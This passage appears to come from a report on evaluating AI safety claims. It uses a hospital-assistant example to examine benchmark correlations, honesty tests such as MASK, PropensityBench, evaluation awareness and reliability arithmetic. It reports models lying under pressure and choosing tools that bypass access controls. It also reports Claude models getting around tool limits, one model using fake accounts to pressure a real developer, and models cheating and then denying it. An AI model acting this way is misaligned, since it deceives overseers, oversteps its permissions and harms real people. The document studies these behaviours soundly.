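In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on the models and the capability tests. The authors don't claim that a correlation will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety training. adamk saw the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and thought the method probably works best when all the models belong to one class, meaning developers trained them with the same mix of techniques.

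That reply answers the objection if people use the correlation to form a first guess about where research is needed. It doesn't help a critic who treats the correlation alone as proof that a particular benchmark measures only capability.

shash42 also predicted that tests of weapons knowledge would start to correlate positively with capability if developers removed such knowledge from their newer models. Refusals can have a similar effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a very capable model looked ignorant. Across their 53 models, the group of tests that includes WMDP still had a strong negative correlation with capability, but more refusals of this kind could change that.

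### Taking capability out of a correlation

Researchers can partly deal with a third factor, such as capability or release date, by calculating a partial correlation. This estimates how closely two things are related once the third has been taken into account. The hospital might find that a vendor's safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with how rarely models give harmful advice on the ward. Capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the benchmark and 0.7 with the outcome on the ward. The formula is:

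partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmark and the outcome, r₁₃ is the correlation between the benchmark and capability, and r₂₃ is the correlation between the outcome and capability. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.04, and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.43, so the partial correlation is about 0.09.

Among equally capable models, the benchmark would barely help predict which one gives less harmful advice. If capability correlated at only 0.3 with both the benchmark and the outcome, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and the benchmark would add a lot of information beyond capability. Even in the first case, the benchmark could help a buyer who knew nothing else about the models, but a general capability index would predict the outcome slightly better.

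Wang and colleagues calculated a partial correlation between a safety test and an outcome, controlling for capability. They ranked the models on all three, measuring capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They then predicted each model's safety-test and outcome ranks from its capability rank and correlated the two sets of prediction errors. A model that ranked higher than predicted on both the safety test and the outcome raised the partial correlation.

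After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no detectable relationship between any of the three main safety tests and success at simulated retail customer service. The study was too small to rule one out, because with 18 models it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The clearest result was a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This agreement is reassuring because the two tests have different tasks and scoring programs. But both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the researchers don't take their agreement as evidence of safety in general.

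A partial correlation adjusts only for what the researchers measured. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning through exam questions, not tool use, so a correlation adjusted for those scores could still partly reflect capabilities that agents need. Researchers could adjust for release date in the same way, but they would need many models that differ in capability and came out at about the same time.

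### A trade-off that disappeared

Small samples may explain many disputes about these correlations. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and specificity on R-Judge. This looked like a trade-off, with models that resisted harmful tasks also tending to flag harmless records as dangerous, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what chance would produce if the rankings were unrelated. A standard approximation gives a similar warning:

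z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

margin of error for z = 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

With r = −0.64 and n = 7, Fisher's z is −0.76, with a 95% margin of 0.98. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. It includes zero, so seven models were not enough to establish a trade-off. With 18 models and a correlation of 0.02, the interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

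The same study's most striking result about capability also weakened with more models. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at the customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. If the pattern held generally, more capable models would be better at their work but less trustworthy.

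When the researchers extended the blackmail and leaking test to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was 0.07. These estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relationship may not have changed. The researchers also didn't repeat the customer-service test on the new models. Still, the −0.44 doesn't establish a general law about capable models.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in training but leaves very few models in each group. Among the six developers with at least four models in the expanded set, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking test and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Among the more capable models in the whole set, safety scores on the blackmail and leaking test ranged from 1% to 100%, so a buyer could have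 predicted very little about a model's behavior in those scenarios just from knowing it was capable.

### Tests that share a name

The correlation method treats each benchmark as a measure of some property, such as bias or refusal. Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks for the same property give consistent results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight. On four of these, the best models scored almost the same as the typical model, and on the other four, formatting problems distorted the rankings. One of the benchmarks with formatting problems had instructions to answer with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. 47 of the models scored zero on those 52 questions.

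They grouped the remaining 48 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in similar orders. Tests of refusal, bias or unsafe-text detection often disagreed, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Two vendors that report different bias benchmarks may therefore get very different results.

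Disagreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which hospital staff use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, that needn't rise and fall together. "Safety" may likewise cover several properties that have little to do with one another. If so, a vendor can't use a result on one property as evidence of the others.

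The way researchers score a test also affects the ranking. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers rated by an AI judge, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. The tests with AI judges all concerned refusal or needless refusal, so it's hard to separate the two influences completely. A clearer example is a multiple-choice test of refusal, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that let models write their own answers.

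The effect was even stronger in bias tests. A benchmark's gender bias score tended to correlate with its racial bias score, and much less with another benchmark's gender bias score. The average difference in correlation was 0.72. These scores seem to depend more on the benchmark's design than on which group of people it asks about.

#### The case of BBQ

BBQ, the bias test with ambiguous and unambiguous questions, is an example of a benchmark with a misleading label. One ambiguous item reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that we can't tell from the passage. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

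Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. As a check, they applied the same method to OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, which fitted its own label much better than any capability label. The BBQ gap was 0.12 for models from before October 2024 and 0.18 for models from that month onwards, so mixing old and new models doesn't explain the difference.

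Desai and colleagues' accuracy figure averages the ambiguous and unambiguous BBQ questions. Ren and colleagues had found that only accuracy on the unambiguous ones correlated with capability, so those questions may account for much of the result. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, so BBQ accuracy may track general ability more than reasoning in particular. Either way, a higher score is weak evidence that a model has become less biased.

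Developers still use BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has listed BBQ under "Bias evaluations" in a system card, next to a test of political bias. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lists a first-person fairness evaluation in its chapter on bias.

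### One safety score or several

A vendor could reasonably average safety test scores if the tests measured one underlying property. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark with a formula much like the one behind the Epoch index, but applied it to single questions, so each question had its own difficulty. They then looked for common factors that could explain the differences between the 134 models with complete results.

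One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness, so knowing that a model rarely repeats misconceptions was almost no help in predicting whether it refuses harmful requests. This supports the hospital testing a model's answers about doses separately from its responses to poisoning requests.

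The factor names may not accurately describe what the factors measure. The "truthfulness" factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. "Contextual harm" combines a health benchmark with AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that software scores by searching for set phrases. The tests in the refusal factor all use language models as judges. Given what Desai and colleagues found about formats, the factors may partly reflect how researchers scored the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say they can't clearly tell whether there are two factors or three.

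Their objection to a simple average holds whichever number is right. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do very well on them. It would fail OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, but that is only one test. In the actual results, models that scored higher on two of the main refusal tests tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could therefore raise the average by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones such as a nurse's question about treating an overdose.

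### What to report beside a safety score

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety score also say what it measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that evaluators should report separate properties separately and justify the weights in any total. Along with the capabilities correlation, these recommendations suggest what a hospital could ask a vendor to provide:

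| What to report | Example for the ward assistant |
|---|---|
| The behaviour tested and the scoring method | Written answers to 500 poisoning requests, rated by two AI judges and checked by a pharmacist |
| The score of a trivial strategy | Refusing everything scores 100% on poisoning requests and 0% on nurses' questions |
| Both kinds of error | Harmful requests that the assistant helped with, and harmless ones that it refused |
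| The same model before and after the change | Results with and without the new safety training, including a medical exam score for each version |
| The capabilities correlation and the measure of capability behind it | A rank correlation of 0.1 with the Epoch index |
| The models used for the correlation, and its uncertainty | 25 models from eight developers, with release dates and a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.5 |
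| Separate results, and the weights in any total | Doses, refusals and accuracy of the log, each with its own score |
| The date of the calculation | A new calculation whenever developers adopt a new kind of safety training |

A small vendor may not be able to test 25 models, but it can test its own assistant with and without the technique it advertises. The hospital should ask for that comparison first.

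## Testing for dishonesty and misalignment apart from factual error

A score for the accuracy of the log shows how often the log is wrong, but not whether the assistant knew better when it wrote it. Suppose the assistant gave one wrong dose on Monday, and the committee asks how many errors it made that day. Its answer depends on what it holds to be true and on whether it says so:

| | Says what it holds to be true | Says something else |
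|---|---|---|
| Correctly holds that it made one error | "One" | "None", to look better |
| Wrongly holds that it made no errors | "None" | "One", because a spotless record looks suspicious |

If the committee checks the answers against the pharmacy's records, it will mark "One" as right and "None" as wrong, whichever column they came from. This check won't show that one of the right answers is a lie and one of the wrong answers is honest. Better records would make the assistant more likely to know about Monday's error, but no more willing to admit it.

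To test for honesty, the hospital needs cases where the assistant knows the facts and has some reason to misstate them. To test for misalignment more generally, it needs cases where the assistant knows what its instructions forbid and could gain something by doing it anyway. If the assistant gives a wrong dose without any reason to, the hospital learns about its reliability but very little about its honesty or alignment.

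### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest test to run is to describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests lack construct validity for agents. In one of their examples, the tester tells a model in a short text that the company will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in a real office would find the news in an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would offer copying as an option. The agent would have to work out that the email mattered and then act over many steps.

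A questionnaire also assumes that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report the prediction truthfully, but truthfulness is what a test of honesty is meant to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the criticism to MACHIAVELLI, the set of adventure games mentioned earlier, because the model only picks from a list of actions. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that nobody yet knows how well a model's answers predict what it does as an agent.

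The objection is weaker when the behaviour is lying in conversation. A model that tells a customer something it believes is false has lied, whether or not it has any tools.

### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test for dishonesty apart from factual error. One of their complaints was that developers kept citing accuracy tests, such as TruthfulQA, as evidence of honesty. Several of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

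Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer. An invented one might be "A paracetamol overdose can/cannot damage the liver". The test then has three steps:

1. The software asks the model about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes/no propositions, it adds two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
2. The software puts the same model under pressure to say something false. In the invented example, its instructions might make it a sales assistant who must keep customers from worrying, and a customer asks whether a few extra tablets could do any harm.
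3. Another language model works out which version of the proposition each answer supports, and a program compares them.

The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the known answer. The test records evasive answers and missing beliefs separately from lies.

The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the software's verdict on 86.4% of them. They also gave GPT-4o a chance to admit its lies after the pressure was removed, and its answers matched the software's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. That is good agreement for a test that relies on one model to interpret another, but a fair number of verdicts could still be wrong.

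These are the results for five of the models. The last column, worked out from the published figures, leaves out evasions and missing beliefs.

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Honest statements | Lies | Lies as a share of honest statements and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |
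| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same factual accuracy, but GPT-4o lied far more often. A buyer who saw only their accuracy scores could not have known this.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, which inflates the scores of models that know very little. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, largely because Llama so often had no belief to contradict or gave no clear answer. When both models had a belief and made a clear statement, Llama lied more often.

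Ren, Agarwal and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the analysis without the cases where a model had no belief. The correlation between compute and honesty was still negative but weaker. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared. The study is therefore good evidence that these models didn't get more honest as developers used more compute, but weaker evidence that they got less honest.

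The stricter version, which counts an example if the model lies at least once in ten runs, also matters to a hospital, because nurses would ask similar questions repeatedly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples in a single run, but on 42.1% of them at least once in ten.

#### Trying to make models more honest

The researchers tried two remedies on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Instructing the models to answer honestly and truthfully raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. The other remedy, LoRRA, compares a model's internal activity when it is told to be honest with its activity when it is told to be dishonest, then trains the model towards the honest pattern. LoRRA raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively.

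Neither remedy gives the model any new facts, so a better drug handbook couldn't produce these gains. Both models still lied sometimes. Some of the gain could also have come from models evading the question more often, since evasions don't count as lies.

#### What MASK leaves out

The published MASK scores end with models from February 2025, so they don't show how honest current models are. MASK also counts only explicit falsehoods, not withheld information. The doctored log is a lie by omission, so an assistant could score well on MASK while leaving its mistakes out of the log every week.

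In many of the examples, the lie also serves whoever wrote the instructions. A model that drafts a false press statement for a company is dishonest towards the public, but it is doing what its user wants, which is closer to misuse than to a system pursuing its own aims.

### Breaking a rule to finish the job

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent's actions instead of its statements. It gives the agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions say that both tools achieve the same result, warn explicitly against the harmful one and describe its consequences. The safe tool returns an error message whenever the agent uses it. The pressure on the agent then builds, for example through a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy.

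An AI assistant on a hospital ward might need last night's records to finish a report before a deadline. The permitted search keeps failing, but another tool would get the records by bypassing the access controls. The test checks whether the assistant switches to that tool as the deadline gets closer.

The benchmark has 979 such scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself without permission). Applying six kinds of pressure to each scenario gives 5,874 tasks. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing harmful tools, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest.

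The harmful tool's name made a surprisingly large difference. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave harmful tools innocuous names but left the tools' functions and the warnings unchanged. For example, they replaced a name that mentioned forcing "privilege escalation" with one about enabling "direct log access". Sehwag and colleagues conclude that some models react to alarming words more than to consequences. A vendor's engineers choose the names of an assistant's tools, probably without thinking of them as safety features, so the hospital should test the assistant with the names it will use.

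In PropensityBench, capability and safety correlated at only about 0.10, and Sehwag and colleagues call capability "largely decoupled" from propensity. The design partly explains this, because both tools are equally easy to use and a more capable model therefore has no advantage. In ordinary work, a more capable agent would get stuck less often and have less reason to break a rule, but it would also find more rules it could break, and the benchmark doesn't measure either effect.

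The safe tool never works, so an agent that obeys the warning can't finish the task. The scores therefore measure what models do in a situation that may be rare, and 79.0% is not an estimate of how often they act harmfully in daily use. The tools are also simulated, and a model might detect that.

### Are the failures systematic or incoherent?

A model that breaks a rule once in ten attempts may have a settled tendency that shows only in some situations, or it may be erratic. The difference affects how much reliability work can reduce severe risk. If the serious failures of capable systems are mostly erratic, the methods that catch wrong doses, such as second checks and repeated answers, should also prevent some catastrophes.

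Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. An incoherence of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures are entirely inconsistent.

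Suppose the hospital replays 100 past shifts many times. Each shift had one error that belongs in the log, and a run scores 1 if the assistant leaves it out and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant leaves out the error in a share p of the runs for a shift, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). Two assistants could then have the same failure rate for very different reasons:

| Assistant | Errors left out | Average bias² | Average variance | Incoherence |
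|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves out the error on the same ten shifts | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out the error 10% of the time on every shift | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant write its shift logs, and the assistant leaves out some errors. If the omissions are random, the assistant looks careless, and the hospital could catch most of them by having it write each log three times and comparing the versions. If it always leaves out errors from the same ten shifts, it looks like it is following a policy, especially if nobody else recorded those errors. Comparing versions wouldn't catch these omissions, because all three would agree.

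The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For exam questions they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and found that other versions gave similar results. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more inconsistent than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate.

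Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but that trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for agents, because many actions are irreversible. A hospital can ask for a dose ten times and compare the answers, but once it has given a child an injection, it can't undo it and try again.

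Some researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though they don't consider accidents harmless.

#### The criticism

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected to the word "incoherence" because it describes the share of error that comes from variance, not how many errors a model makes. A superhuman system could count as highly incoherent if its few errors were mostly variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also found the results on model size mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

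One of the researchers agreed with some of this, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

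Even that finding has another possible explanation. The questions may allow a long chain of reasoning to justify more of the available answers than a short one, in which case longer attempts would vary more regardless of the model.

The choice of tasks is the bigger problem for judging safety claims. A model has no reason to mislead anyone about a science question, so its errors on such questions reveal little about whether it would mislead people when it had a reason to. The tests of attitudes to AI risk are more relevant, but they are questionnaires, so they measure what a model says rather than how it acts.

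The researchers also say their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. The ward assistant's training did have one, since it rewarded short logs. The researchers expect bias to dominate in such cases as models improve, and conclude that goals developers train into a system by mistake deserve relatively more attention. Their argument therefore supports reliability work against random accidents, but gives no reason to expect that work to fix the assistant's log.

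### Conduct that better facts would not have prevented

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

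More accurate information would probably not have prevented most of this behavior. A model that gets around a limit usually has accurate information about how the limit works, and more information about the website might have helped it do so sooner. The form is a possible exception, because a model might submit one after mistaking it for a test page.

Anthropic examined that sort of excuse in more serious incidents, where models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. A model that attacks because it thinks everything around it is simulated may be acting on a factual error. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that this was not a simulation, changing nothing else. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

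This is useful evidence, although it concerns only one transcript, from a model instructed to carry out an attack. Anthropic also noted that the models pursued no goal beyond solving the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5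 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The incident also shows a weakness in measuring incoherence across runs. If each run scores 1 for going beyond the exercise and 0 for staying within it, nine out of 43 gives an incoherence of 34 ÷ 43, or 79%. By that measure the failures were mostly random, but setting up fake accounts to win over a developer takes persistence. A model can pursue one goal persistently within a run even if its behavior varies between runs. Repeating the task and comparing the results wouldn't have helped the developer.

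AISI has also tested whether models admit to breaking rules. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five models in that test cheated on cyber tasks and most would not admit it when asked. The denials may worry the hospital committee more than the cheating, because the committee relies on the assistant's own account.

### When a model recognises the test

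All these tests have the weakness that a model can behave well just because it realises it is being tested. A quiz about doses mostly lacks this weakness, since realising that it is in a test isn't enough for a model to get a dose right.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose the hospital's assistant were equally suspicious, and it never left an error out of the log in 500 trials where it could have. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Pieces, the true rate of omissions is probably below 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. But if the assistant suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 20 trials show what it does when it doesn't suspect one. For those, the limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%.

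That calculation assumes the worst case, in which the other 480 trials reveal nothing about ordinary behaviour. A model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Anthropic's investigators found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

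A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects its conduct to be graded, or worse if it decides that the victims aren't real. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the cyber exercise because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models may be no safer than Mythos 5 outside the test.

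As models become more capable, they get better at recognising tests. Their scores on a misalignment test could therefore improve even if their aims had not changed. A vendor could then mistakenly present the higher scores as evidence of better behaviour.

The natural backup is to monitor models in use, often with a second AI system that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. But AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The hospital can check the log more simply, by comparing what the assistant wrote on ordinary working days with the server's own record of every answer. The assistant then has no staged scenario to recognise, and if it behaves well because it expects someone to check, the patients still benefit.

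### Is this only product safety?

Some critics doubt that tests on current models reveal much about catastrophic risk. They accept that a future system far more capable than people might deceive its makers for years or resist being switched off. But researchers look for early signs of this by putting today's models in scenarios where two aims conflict and the model must act, then report misalignment when it takes the alarming option. The critics think this result shows only that the model can reason about the scenario, and that its training didn't settle what to do in such a conflict.

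The sceptics also worry that the follow-up work usually consists of more testing, monitoring and patching, which a company has to do anyway before customers will trust its product. Donors who wanted to prevent a catastrophe may therefore end up funding ordinary quality control.

The point about money is persuasive. The hospital and the vendor both have good reason to fund an honest log, the hospital by paying for it and the vendor by providing it, so neither needs a charity's help. The point about scenarios is less convincing after the AISI incident, because the developer Mythos 5 pressured was real even though its task was artificial.

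Anthropic's stated reason for continuing case studies on current models is that the studies turn abstract threats into something people can measure. Once researchers have found an agent that altered records or coached a human, they can look for similar failures elsewhere and build safeguards against them. Anthropic says it has since made substantial progress on an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail.

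Whether such progress reduces catastrophic risk depends on whether it carries over to more capable models. A server record that the assistant has no permission to edit should still work with a more capable assistant, as long as the assistant can't get around the permissions. Training that stops blackmail in a well-known test might not work on a more capable model, which is more likely to recognise the test. A donor could reasonably fund research into which safeguards carry over, since a vendor that only needs its current product to work has less reason to do so.

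## Estimating net risk when a more reliable system is used more

If an AI assistant makes fewer mistakes, people tend to give it more work. Suppose the ward assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and gets 5% of them wrong. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 1%. Nurses come to rely on it, other wards ask for it, and soon it answers 10,000 questions a day. It now gives 100 wrong answers a day instead of 50, even though each answer is one-fifth as likely to be wrong.

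The break-even point is easy to work out:

break-even growth in use = old error rate ÷ new error rate

Here that is 5% ÷ 1%, or a fivefold rise. The assistant makes no more errors in total than before as long as it answers no more than 5,000 questions a day.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes reliability in "nines", where the number of nines is −log₁₀(error rate). An error rate of 10% is one nine and 1% is two. When use rises tenfold, a system needs one more nine to keep the number of errors level. The assistant went from 1.3 nines to 2, a gain of 0.7, which isn't quite enough.

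But 100 errors a day may still be an improvement, depending on who answered the other 9,000 questions before. If nurses answered them from memory and got 3% wrong, they made 270 errors a day on top of the assistant's 50, so the total has fallen from 320 to 100. If a pharmacist answered them and got only 0.2% wrong, the total has risen from 68 to 100. Using the assistant more reduces total errors if the people it replaced were wrong more than about 0.56% of the time (50 ÷ 9,000). If nobody asked these questions before, the assistant's wrong answers to them add new errors, and its right answers add new benefits.

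### More authority and less checking

A wrong dose on a screen does no harm if a nurse notices it. A fuller estimate is therefore:

expected harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average severity

Nurses may check less as the assistant improves. A nurse who checked every answer found a mistake about once in 20 answers with the old version and now finds one in 100, so it would be natural to stop checking.

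| | Questions per day | Errors per day | Share nobody catches | Uncaught errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| New assistant, same checking | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| New assistant, less checking | 10,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Suppose the hospital then lets the assistant order drugs instead of only suggesting them, and the average uncaught error does three times as much harm. The 40 uncaught errors now do as much harm as 120 would have done before. That is 24 times the original harm, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

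An average can also hide the risk of a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their notional risk equation by dividing by the "ability to cope", meaning how well people can recover from an accident. A hospital can often recover from one wrong dose, but it would struggle if the assistant controlled every drug pump and made the same mistake on all of them at once.

### Accuracy also helps the wrongdoer

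For misuse, the accuracy term works the other way:

expected harm from misuse = harmful requests × share the assistant helps with × chance the help works × severity

If, as before, one question in 100,000 is about poisoning a relative and the assistant helps with 10% of those, it gives one harmful answer every two or three years at 1,000 questions a day. At 10,000 questions a day, it gives nearly four a year. To cancel out the growth in use, the vendor would have to train the assistant to help with at most 1% of such requests.

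That calculation assumes that harmful requests grow in step with ordinary ones. They might not. More questions from nurses don't lead more people to seek help with poisoning someone, and some of those who do would otherwise have used another chatbot. But better accuracy would still matter to those who do ask. Going from 95% to 99% correct makes little difference to a single answer, but it raises the chance of success for a 20-step plan, in which every step has to be right, from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 82% (0.99²⁰). Reliability is most useful to a wrongdoer in long, complicated projects, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

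### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

The same arithmetic applies to honest work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents and found that failures compound as tasks get longer, and that agents that can do each step often can't do the whole job. It also found real progress on short web tasks, choosing a single tool and narrow coding tasks.

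The most direct study of whether agents have become more dependable is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | The assistant books the same appointment every time |
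| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | "Stop the antibiotic" and "end the antibiotic" have the same effect |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | It is less sure of the doses it gets wrong |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the result is | It doesn't open another patient's record |

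Consistency of outcomes was measured by running each task five times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, because its results are just as predictable. A high consistency score therefore doesn't mean that an agent does little harm.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA required web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulated airline customer service. Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Many models still did worse when the instructions were reworded, though they coped well with broken tools. Smaller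 models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The predictability part of their overall score is the Brier score, which, as explained earlier, also rewards accuracy. This is a weakness, but it makes the result more convincing, because rising accuracy should have raised the overall score, which still hardly moved.

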